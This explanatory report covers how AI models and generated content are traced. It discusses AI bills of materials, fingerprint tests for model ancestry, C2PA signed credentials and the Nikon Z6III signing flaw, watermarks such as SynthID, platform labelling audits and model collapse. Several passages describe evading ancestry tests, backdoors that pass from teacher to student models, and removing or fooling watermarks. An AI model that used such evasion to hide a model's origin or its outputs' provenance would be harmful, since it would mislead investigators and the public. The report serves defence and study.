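In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 13 other countries updated the minimum contents of a bill of materials for software of every kind. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaces a list from 2021 and adds hashes, licences, the author's signature and the generation context. The agencies also ask authors to state when they don't know something. The list applies to AI systems but has no fields specific to them. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) reports that it refers readers to the G7 guidance for those fields. CISA considers full verification of a bill's accuracy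 beyond the scope of these minimum elements.

### A bill for Tern-Med

Suppose the university publishes a bill of materials for Tern-Med, and a training service at SLSA Level 3 signed the record of the run. The software firm could classify the entries like this:

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | The university | Verified by its signature |
| Model hash | *r*₂ | Verified by hashing the firm's copy |
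| Parent model | Tern, *r*₁ | Verified, if the firm trusts the training service |
| Hash of training data | *d* | Verified, if the firm trusts the training service |
| Training settings | Three passes over the data | Verified, if the firm trusts the training service |
| Content of training data | Hospital letters with names removed | Declared only |
| Licence | Apache-2.0 | Declared only |
| Limitations | Not tested on drug doses | Declared only |
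| Energy used in training | Unknown | Not stated |

Without the training service's record, the parent model, the data hash and the settings would also be merely declared, even if the university signed the whole bill of materials.

The firm can check some of the declared entries itself. For example, it can look for names in the letters if the university lets it read them. SPDX similarly distinguishes the *declared* licence, which the publisher states, from the *concluded* licence, which the bill's author settles on after examining the evidence. An author who can't decide enters "NoAssertion", which is more useful than a guess.

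### How complete generated bills are

Few publishers write bills of materials by hand, so researchers have studied what automatic tools produce. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool reads a model's page on the hub and writes a CycloneDX file. It then scores the file out of 100:

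score = *P* × Σ (*fᵢ* / *tᵢ*) × *wᵢ*,

where *fᵢ* is the number of fields present in category *i*, *tᵢ* is the number of fields in that category, *wᵢ* is the category's weight and *P* is a penalty for missing important fields.

The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. The fields that identify a model were nearly always there, while those describing how it was made and where it might fail often weren't:

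| Field | Share of bills containing it |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The average makes the bills look more informative than they are, because even a nearly undocumented model can score 46.6, the lowest score in the study. The lowest results in the five categories add up to 20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1, and a 5% penalty reduces this to 46.6. Most of these points come from fields that the tool can fill in for any model, such as the format version and the download address. The best model in the study scored only about 22 points more.

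Some of the information may be missing because of the tool that generated the bills. Seven fields in the model-card category, including intended use and performance metrics, were absent from all 97,940 bills. It's hard to believe that none of the publishers stated an intended use, so the tool probably doesn't extract that information or puts it somewhere else. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limits may affect which fields appear, but they treat the empty fields mainly as gaps in documentation.

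The dataset figure is much higher than the 7.1% that Jewitt and colleagues found across the hub, probably in part because this study left out models that hardly anyone downloads. Of the models whose publishers cited a research paper, 64.93% listed a dataset, compared with 35.35% of the others.

A high score is weak evidence of a well-documented origin. Many of the 269 models with the top score are GGUF copies that other people had quantised or re-uploaded. Tern-Med-Q4 could score as well as Tern if the hobbyist filled in the same fields. A false entry also raises the score as much as a true one.

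### How accurate they are

Completeness is much easier to measure than accuracy, because checking accuracy requires knowing the right answers. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) finds that most studies report errors in generated bills, even for ordinary software. In one study it covers, the bills consistently listed fewer components than the software contained.

The evidence for AI is thinner. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) tested their own generator on eight open-source projects. The generator runs inside the developer's systems and can copy settings and results from MLflow, which logs training runs. It uses a language model to write the prose fields from the code and documentation. They rated 59% of the 124 resulting fields as perfect and 32% as good, meaning only minor details were missing. The remaining 9%, about 11 fields, had substantial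 gaps or factual errors.

The fields copied from logs were consistently correct. Most errors came from the language model, which sometimes invented details or lost track of long files. It had particular trouble describing a model's limitations, because the project files often did not mention them. Readers of the finished bill might not be able to tell an invented limitation from a documented one, so leaving the field empty could be safer than having the language model fill it. The tool's own makers did the rating, and eight projects are too few to establish a general error rate, but copying from logs looks safer than generating text.

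### Deciding what to accept

A firm that requires complete, verified records will reject nearly everything on a public hub. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that checks a model's signatures and attestations, scans its files and refuses unsafe formats such as pickle before the model enters the firm's systems. The gate then admits, blocks or quarantines the model. For a quarantined model, it records which evidence is missing and what the publisher could do, such as supply a signature or convert the weights to a safer format.

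Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate. They plan to measure how long the checks take, how often the checks stop harmless models and how much work quarantine creates for staff. That workload could determine whether firms keep using such a gate, since most models on hubs would arrive without the signed records it checks for.

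## Recovering a model's ancestry from its weights and outputs

An investigator who receives a model without a signed record can look for evidence of its ancestry in the model itself. Researchers call this evidence a model fingerprint, a measurable trait of the weights or outputs that a model tends to share with its descendants but not with unrelated models. A fingerprint arises from ordinary training, unlike a watermark, which a developer has to add in advance, so investigators can also test models that are already public.

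Derived models keep traces of their parent because their makers start from the parent's weights and usually change them only a little. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) points out that training a derived model until these traces disappeared would cost almost as much as training a new one. In the paper's experiments, a derived model's answers matched its true parent's more often than any other candidate's in about nine out of ten cases.

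### Comparing answers with a suspected parent

Their test needs only the models' answers, so it could help with products such as Cursor's Composer 2, whose customers never see the model file.

Suppose the company that made Tern suspects that a chatbot called Petrel runs on a derived copy. It would proceed as follows:

1. The company collects random unfinished sentences of 5 to 20 words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". It avoids sentences with an obvious next word, because almost any model would complete them in the same way.
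2. It gives every sentence to Tern and to Petrel and records the first token that each model adds.
3. It calculates how often the two models agree.
4. It does the same for Petrel and several control models, which have a similar purpose and ability to Tern but are not ancestors of Petrel.
5. It tests whether Petrel agrees with Tern significantly more often than with every one of the controls.

For *T* prompts, the agreement between Tern (*f*) and Petrel (*g*) is

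μ = (1/*T*) × Σ 1[*f*(*xⱼ*) = *g*(*xⱼ*)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. The company compares μ with μᵢ, Petrel's agreement with control *i*, using a z-test. In its standard form for two shares, each measured on *T* prompts, the statistic is

*z* = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*),

where *p* is the average of μ and μᵢ. Each *z* gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

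Each extra test adds another chance of a false result, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction. The company sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and checks that the *k*-th is at most 0.05/(*m* − *k* + 1). It concludes that Petrel derives from Tern only if every p-value passes.

In an invented example with 1,000 prompts, Petrel agrees with Tern on 52% of them:

| Control model | Agreement with Petrel | *z* | p-value | Limit |
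|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 38% | 6.29 | below 0.000001 | 0.017 |
| B | 41% | 4.93 | below 0.000001 | 0.025 |
| A | 47% | 2.24 | 0.013 | 0.05 |

All three comparisons pass, so the company reports a match. If control A had agreed with Petrel on 49% of the prompts, its p-value would have been 0.09 and the test would have failed. With 3,000 prompts, the same 49% would have given a p-value of 0.01 and the test would have passed. More prompts make smaller differences significant, whether or not those differences come from ancestry.

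Nikolić and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested two collections of models from Hugging Face. One contained 10 pre-trained models with 1 to 4 billion weights and 100 models fine-tuned from them. The other contained 57 pre-trained models and 383 derived models, all with fewer than a billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, precision (the share of reported matches that were correct) was 90% to 95%, and recall (the share of derived models that the test found) was 80% to 90%. On the smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%.

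Using the 500 prompts on which known models disagree most gave similar accuracy to using 3,000, but the formal limit on false results no longer applies when prompts are chosen this way.

These figures come from tests against all possible parents at once. When the researchers tested one suspected parent at a time, precision was close to 100%. But they paired many derived models with a randomly chosen wrong parent, which is easier to rule out than the close relatives likely to come up in a real dispute.

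### Control models and false accusations

The result depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. If the university tested a rival's medical model using only general chatbots as controls, its outputs might be closer to Tern-Med's than to any chatbot's simply because both medical models had learned medical language.

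A control with undisclosed Tern ancestry causes the opposite error. It agrees with Tern's other descendants unusually often, so a real descendant may fail the test. Investigators can't easily exclude such controls because many publishers leave the base-model field empty.

Two models can also answer alike because they learned from the same text. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two Pythia models trained separately, one on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on a version of it without duplicates. The two models agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while one of them agreed with its fine-tuned descendant on only 77.1%. The agreement test linked the two independent models with a p-value of about 0.00001.

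This was not quite a fair trial of the original test, because Kuditipudi and colleagues took their prompts from the Pile, which both models were trained on. But the pattern was similar with Nikolić and colleagues' own prompts. A smaller pair of Pythia models, also trained on the two versions of the Pile, agreed on 62% of those prompts, compared with an average of 33% for pairs of pre-trained models. The usual safeguard is to include models trained on similar data among the controls, but the company can do this only if it knows what data Petrel was trained on and if such models exist.

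### Using a model's distinctive mistakes

Stemma, the test by Zhang and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions, so a change in a model's wording matters less. The company would look for questions that Tern confidently gets wrong, choosing the same answer even when the options are reordered, and where an unrelated model rarely chooses that answer. It would then put these questions to Petrel and count how often Petrel makes the same mistakes. To select the questions, the company would need Tern's internal scores for each option, but it would need only text answers from Petrel.

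In a small comparison, selecting the questions widened the gap between a related model and an unrelated one. On 40 random questions, Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its instruction-tuned descendant 32 times and the same answer as the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

Stemma identified 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate across 770 pairs that covered various changes to the weights. It did better on 1,260 pairs that tested differences in how providers run a model, such as the prompt template or text generation settings, identifying 93.5% of related pairs at the same false positive rate.

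A false-alarm rate of 1% can still produce many false accusations. Suppose the company screens 1,000 models, 10 of which derive from Tern. At the rates for the 770 pairs, it would find about 9 of the 10 but also flag about 10 of the 990 unrelated models, so roughly half of the flagged models would be unrelated to Tern. A match is more likely to be correct if the company already had a reason to suspect that model.

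### Using the order of the training data

The company could avoid the problem of similar training data if it recorded the order of Tern's training texts. Language models tend to memorize recent training examples better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare this to a palimpsest, a manuscript in which traces of older writing remain under the new. A model fine-tuned from Tern may inherit these faint differences in memorization.

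For each training passage *xᵢ*, the company measures the probability that Petrel assigns to it, *P*(*xᵢ*). Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the company also measures the probability from an unrelated reference model, *P*₀(*xᵢ*). It then calculates

ρ = Spearman(log *P*(*xᵢ*) − log *P*₀(*xᵢ*), *tᵢ*),

where *tᵢ* is the passage's position in Tern's training. Spearman's correlation compares rankings, so it is positive if Petrel tends to favour the passages that Tern read later.

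If the company shuffled its data before training, any correlation between the order and a model unconnected to that training run would be due to chance, and the company can calculate exactly how unlikely such a correlation is. This holds even if both models were trained on identical texts, provided their developers shuffled the texts separately. The test correctly found no significant link between the two Pythia models that the agreement test had failed to tell apart.

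Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models with 1 to 12 billion weights, fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families with public training data. In their main test for descent, nearly all had p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less. The three weakest results came from models with 1.4 billion weights, the smallest Pythia size they report for that test, and two of these showed no evidence of descent. All three had become much worse than their parents at predicting the original training text.

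The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. The model *pythia-2.8b-deduped* is documented as trained on the Pile without duplicates, but its memorization showed no trace of the deduplicated dataset's order. It matched the order of the full Pile, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 64 million tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001, at a cost of about $180 for one of OpenAI's smaller models at May 2025 prices. If a service returns only text, the company can estimate the probabilities from the answers, but the evidence is then weaker.

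Two other methods attempt to identify a model from its text alone. One searches the text for phrases from the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most social media accounts would supply. The other repeats the last part of Tern's training with the data in different orders, then checks whether the original Tern assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. It can work with a few hundred tokens, but the retraining takes a lot of compute.

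An outsider can't run these tests without knowing the training order. Many companies keep their data private, although the researchers suggest a company could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A match also identifies a training order rather than a particular set of weights. Four Pythia models of different sizes all matched the same order because their developers used that order for each.

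### Comparing the weights directly

If both model files are available, an investigator can compare their weights without querying either model. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares a pattern in the weights that, unlike a hash, usually survives small changes.

Their method works on residual networks, which include most language models. Such a network consists of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the data passing through it. In a simple block, one matrix of weights, *W*ᵢₙ, processes the incoming data and another, *W*ₒᵤₜ, produces the correction. The investigator multiplies the matrices:

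*M* = *W*ₒᵤₜ*W*ᵢₙ.

Training gives *M* a strong component along the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Independently trained models share this component, so it says nothing about ancestry. The investigator removes it:

*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) × *I*,

where tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries, *d* is the width of the matrix and *I* is the identity matrix. The lineage score is the average similarity between the remaining patterns in matching blocks of the two models. Relatives should score close to 1 and unrelated models close to 0.

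Thakur and Khoury tested the score on small GPT-2-style models with about 30 million weights:

| Compared with the original model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with an adapter, then merged | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned for one pass over the data | 0.980 |
| Pruned by removing 30% to 70% of the weights | 0.937 |
| Distilled student | 0.002 |
| Independently trained | 0.003 |

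Another comparison was between Meta's Llama-2-7B and public models. Llama-2-7B's chat version and Vicuna, another fine-tuned model, scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same design scored below 0.001.

The gap is wide, but seven unrelated models are too few for a strong statistical claim. The method reports a match if the suspect scores higher than all the unrelated models. With *n* unrelated models, a match supports a p-value of at most 1/(*n* + 1), which is 12.5% for seven. An investigator would need 19 independent models of the same design to reach 5%, and that many may not exist for less popular designs.

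The method deliberately gives distilled students a low score because they don't inherit their teacher's weights. But students can learn a teacher's backdoor, so this is a serious gap for a company trying to trace a fault. The method also can't compare models with different numbers of blocks or different widths, and it doesn't work on services that keep their weights private.

### Finding several possible ancestors

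Tern-Med-Q4 has two model ancestors, Tern and Tern-Med, and a merged model may have more. A test that returns only the closest match will miss some of them. But testing every candidate separately makes a false match more likely. If each of 50 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is 92%.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, propose a procedure that returns a set of possible ancestors:

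1. Measure the average distance between the target model's answers and those of each candidate, for instance the share of prompts on which their first tokens differ.
2. Find the closest candidate and test whether it is unusually close. To do this, shuffle the distances among the candidates for each prompt, many times over, and count how often chance alone produces such a close match.
3. If that happens in no more than 5% of the shuffles, move the candidate into the set of possible ancestors and repeat the test on the rest.
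4. Stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

The stated guarantee is that, as the number of prompts grows, the set will contain all true ancestors with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the 5% limit in the example. The experiments used 455 Hugging Face models with up to 3 billion weights, and usually 100,000 prompts. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 members.

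The guarantee covers the error of missing a true ancestor, but not the error of naming an unrelated model. Qiu and colleagues show that the procedure also excludes unrelated models if every true ancestor is closer to the target than every unrelated model is. The two Pythia models trained on the same text show how that assumption can fail. The procedure also relies on ancestors leaving a measurable trace. If later training has made Petrel no closer to Tern than to other models, the procedure will stop without naming Tern. It can also name only models that the investigator included as candidates.

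### Filling gaps in hub metadata

A hub could use such tests to suggest a parent for models whose publishers left the base-model field empty. Nikolić and colleagues did something similar when they built their collection of smaller models, inferring undeclared parents from the models' names, descriptions and similar weights. They rate these links as less reliable than declared ones, so some of the errors they later counted against their test may have been errors in the inferred family tree.

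Comparing two models' weights can show that they are related, but often not which came first. Thakur and Khoury mention a method, MoTHer, that reconstructs whole family trees, but it needs a collection of models rather than a pair.

A hub that publishes inferred parents should label them as inferred and give the test and score that support them. Otherwise later users will read a statistical guess as the model publisher's statement, and researchers may use it as the correct answer when they evaluate the next test. Labelled guesses could still help the company find descendants of Tern that need checking for a fault, and a wrong guess would lead only to an unnecessary check.

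### Deliberate evasion

Most of the accuracy figures come from models whose makers weren't trying to hide anything. Nikolić and colleagues exclude deliberate evasion from their work, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider hasn't adapted the model or its service to avoid the test. A provider who recognises the test questions or deliberately alters the answers could weaken the evidence.

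Direct access to the weights makes some disguises less effective. A maker can rearrange a network's internal parts without changing its answers, which makes simple comparisons of weights unreliable. Thakur and Khoury's score stayed the same under the common rearrangements they tried, because the rearrangements cancel out when the investigator multiplies the matrices. However, in an experiment on small networks, an attack lowered the score to the level of unrelated models while reducing performance by only 1.5%. A negative result is therefore weak evidence of independence when the maker had a reason to hide the model's origin.

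### What a result can support in a dispute

A strong match is good reason to ask the maker of Petrel for training logs, early checkpoints and an explanation. The match is more convincing if tests that rely on different traces agree, for instance if Petrel shares Tern's unusual mistakes and also shows traces of the order of Tern's training data.

In the agreement test, a p-value of 0.01 means that a difference in agreement this large would be rare if Petrel really agreed with Tern no more often than with the control. It does not mean that Petrel has a 1% chance of being independent, since similar training data could also explain the difference. The training-order test comes closer to the question in dispute because it tests independence from one particular training run.

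Qiu and colleagues propose using the p-value from their test as a "non-infringement score". It averaged above 0.85 when the candidates included no ancestor of the model and was near zero when they included one. A high score means only that the test didn't find a link to any of the candidates. It doesn't prove that the model is original, and a score of 0.85 doesn't mean there is an 85% chance that it is.

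A match may also point to the wrong relative. Suppose the university finds that a rival's model closely resembles Tern-Med. The rival may have fine-tuned Tern without using Tern-Med. The university would have to show that the rival's model is closer to Tern-Med than to Tern or to other medical models derived from Tern. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first, though release dates and training logs may.

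Even proof of descent doesn't establish wrongdoing, because the licence may allow derived models. Thakur and Khoury warn that their score is not a legal determination and call for human review alongside metadata and release records.

The accuser's choices also need checking. A company could try several sets of prompts and controls and report only the one that produced a match. With the training-order test, it could invent an order after seeing which passages Petrel assigns the highest probability. The two sides should agree on the prompts, controls and threshold, or have an independent expert set them, before anyone queries the disputed model. For the training-order test, the company would also need evidence that its order is genuine, such as a hash of the full list, with the hash placed in a public log before the dispute began.

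## Marking and signing generated content

The company can test Petrel by sending it thousands of prompts. Someone who finds a single photograph or page of text on the web has only that item to examine, and often can't tell whether a model was involved. The content's creator can help by attaching a signed record of its origin to the file. They can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself that a matching detector can recognise.

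### How a Content Credential works

The main standard for signed records is Content Credentials. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and several camera makers. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of one of the hospital's wards with a camera that supports the standard. Following the structure in the specification from C2PA, the camera makes a manifest:

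1. It writes *assertions*, which are statements about the picture, such as the time and the camera model.
2. It hashes the picture and adds the hash as another assertion. This binds the record to the file.
3. It gathers the hashes of all the assertions into a *claim*.
4. It signs the claim and stores the manifest in the picture file, along with a certificate.

The hospital's designer then crops the picture and uses an AI tool to add a patient in a bed. The picture no longer matches the camera's hash, so the editing program writes a second manifest. This one lists the original photograph as an *ingredient* and includes the hash of the first manifest:

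| | First manifest | Second manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The camera | The editing program |
| Assertions | Taken with a camera | Cropped; patient added with AI |
| Ingredient | None | The original photograph, with the hash of the first manifest |
| Binding | Hash of the original picture | Hash of the edited picture |

A reader's software starts with the newest manifest and works back. It can check both signatures, but it doesn't have the original picture, so it can't recompute that picture's hash. The reader has to trust that the editing program checked the hash when the designer opened the file. C2PA also recommends making a new manifest only at significant moments, such as when a picture is created or exported, so one manifest may sum up an hour of editing.

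The signer is usually a device or program, not a person. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a study of evidence across the life of a media file, verification can't reveal unrecorded events or establish that the scene is real.

### The Nikon Z6III

In late August 2025, Nikon released firmware that made its Z6III camera the first Nikon product to support the company's signing service. Within days, an owner, Adam Horshack, found a flaw in the mode that combines several exposures into one picture. The camera would accept an image from another Z6III that had no signing function, combine it with a new shot and sign the result, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

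Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, but this only stopped more owners from installing certificates. Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane too, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He did this without stealing a key or breaking any cryptography, and the signature was valid even though the signed information about the picture was false.

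Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revocation works only if the software that verifies images checks for it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025. When the paper was published in April 2026, Adobe's verification tool still reported the signature on one of Horshack's AI images as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

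The C2PA specifications make checking whether a certificate has been revoked optional to protect privacy, since asking a server about a certificate can reveal which files someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that software could download a list of revoked certificates without revealing anything, but the specifications forbid such lists. Revocation also harms honest photographers whose pictures carry certificates from the same batch.

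### Other weaknesses in the standard

The same researchers altered the timestamp on a signed picture without the checking tools detecting the change, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. They also changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone leaves the location outside the hashed part of the file so that users can delete it later, but this also lets anyone replace it. A picture from a pilot project of the Arizona Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

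Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA meets none of its security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. Their evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first, because none of their published examples changes the visible picture while leaving the signature intact, and most users want protection against exactly that. They acknowledge that version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, though version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

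### Watermarks in text

A manifest has to be attached to a file, so it is lost when someone copies a chatbot's answer into an email. A watermark stays with the copied text because it is a pattern in the choice of words.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model writes each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding text to pseudo-randomly select a fraction γ of the vocabulary as favoured tokens, then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose them. The favoured set changes at every position, so readers see no pattern. In text written without the key, about a fraction γ of the tokens will be favoured.

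The detector recreates the favoured sets from the key and counts the number *g* of favoured tokens among the *T* tokens in the text. It then calculates

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)),

which says how many standard deviations the count lies above the number expected by chance. Take 200 tokens with γ = 0.25. Chance alone would give about 50 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or 6.1. If the detector counts 80, then *z* = 30/6.1, or about 4.9. Unmarked text would reach that count less than once in 400,000 tries.

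Short texts give much weaker evidence. With the same 40% share, a text of 50 tokens contains 20 favoured ones, and *z* falls to 2.4. About one in 70 unmarked texts would score as high. If a person wrote half of the 200 tokens, the expected count of favoured tokens is 65, and *z* also falls to about 2.4. The calculation treats each token as a separate draw, so a text that repeats the same phrases can get a misleading score.

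### SynthID and other deployed systems

Watermarking text by favouring some tokens slightly distorts what the model writes. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is designed to avoid this. Anthropic uses a version of it and explains the principle in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). After "The weather today was cold and", a model might give "overcast" and "grey" the same probability, and normally it would use a random number to choose between them. The watermark instead derives that number from a key and the preceding few words. Each word keeps its usual chance of being chosen, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match it.

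Google DeepMind tried the watermark on part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' ratings. However, the watermark only works where the model can choose between several words. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's book, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". WardNote's summaries would have the same problem, since the letters determine the names, diagnoses and doses.

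The detector can show only that Claude was probably involved in producing a text. It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it translated or heavily edited, and it can't detect text from other companies' models, which have different keys. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that several older models may not mark their text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

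A larger gap is that the watermark in this method comes from the program that chooses the tokens, not from the model's weights. Even if the company watermarks everything it serves from Tern, the hobbyist can download the weights and generate unwatermarked text with an ordinary random number generator. Some image methods avoid this problem. Stable Signature, for example, trains the mark into the part of the model that draws the final picture, though someone with the weights could still train that part further to remove the mark.

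Unlike its text watermark, Google's image watermark uses one neural network to add a faint signal to the finished picture and another to read it, as *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes. In September 2025 only Google, Meta and Amazon were known to have deployed invisible watermarks, according to the survey *AI Watermarking* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026) reports that by May 2026 OpenAI, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia had agreed to use Google's SynthID, and that Google said it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos.

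### How well watermarks survive

The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) compares published methods. It lists SynthID's image watermark as surviving more than 99% of common edits, and another image watermark as readable after the picture is printed and photographed. Text watermarks are weaker. The survey rates the favoured-token method as fragile under paraphrasing, and SynthID-Text as moderately robust for long texts. These results come from separate papers with different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

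A deliberate attack is also a harder test for a watermark than ordinary editing. According to the survey, no watermark is secure against a determined attacker who knows exactly how it works. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for detectors from 13 companies, found six, and fooled five of them. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person made something.

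### What platforms do with the marks

Signed metadata is even easier to lose, because screenshots don't copy it and many sites discard it when they process an upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential and posted it on eight platforms, all of which removed the credential. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*).

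One video is a small test, but larger ones also found large gaps. Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items on five platforms that autumn, and the platforms labelled 169. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items. In September 2026 Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools and checked for labels a day later:

| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
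|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

Instagram went from worst to best between the two audits, but they used different tools, and the second tested at most two files from each tool. Some failures came from mismatched formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* notes that Meta's AI tool used a type of image metadata that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's Content Credentials but missed Google's.

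A platform can also read a credential, show a label and then delete the credential. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the posts again where they could and found most of the original metadata gone. The marks that Google's and OpenAI's own detectors read had mostly survived. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the files, so a labelled clip saved from any of the others and reposted elsewhere would usually lose its label.

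The tests so far used files fresh from an AI tool, but real posts may already have lost their marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 posts found with search terms such as "flood" and "war", and identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 had a platform label. The sample is small, and the researchers counted only fakes with clear visible signs, so they may have missed the most convincing ones.

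Watermarks and manifests can support each other, because a watermark survives most copying but holds little information, while a manifest holds a full history but is easily lost. If the editing program stores a copy of the ward picture's manifest online and puts its identifier into a watermark, a reader who finds only a screenshot may still be able to recover the history. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as "silent when absent", and a reader who finds neither mark learns nothing about the picture's history.

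### Generated content in the next training set

The non-profit's crawler also finds no mark. When it collects web pages for the next Commonpage, it saves a chatbot's article the same way as a journalist's, and the company then trains a new Tern on both.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for several generations. The models got steadily worse at predicting real text and began to produce sentences that the original model would hardly ever have written. The researchers called this model collapse.

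When models are trained on text from earlier models, rare content disappears first. Suppose a drug's name makes up one in 10,000 words, and a model writes 10,000 words to train its successor. The chance that the name never appears is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. A successor that learned only by counting words would then never use the name, and neither would any later model. Real language models give unseen words a small probability, so the loss is more gradual.

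The result depends on throwing the old data away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round, the models declined only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues made this the centre of their reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new data to everything collected before. In a simple statistical model, linear regression, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the error after *n* generations is at most the first generation's error multiplied by

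1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

which never exceeds 1.65. Each generation's mistakes make up a smaller share of the growing dataset. Their experiments with language and image models showed the same pattern.

Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly remain, so a runaway collapse looks unlikely as long as developers keep their older human-written data. But unmarked synthetic text can still do harm. Generated articles can repeat errors, and a model can pass on its traits through text that seems unrelated to them. To keep the share of human-written pages from falling, the non-profit would also need to know which new pages people wrote.

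Watermarks could only partly help identify generated text. Checking for them would require a detector for every company's key, and Anthropic currently offers its text detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, researchers and the media. Text from models that never had a watermark would still go undetected.

### Marking duties in the European Union

Companies' voluntary promises left many of these gaps, and laws now require some marks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It gives different duties to providers, who put an AI system on the market, and deployers, who use one:

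- Providers must make sure that generated text, images, audio and video carry a machine-readable mark.
- Deployers must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

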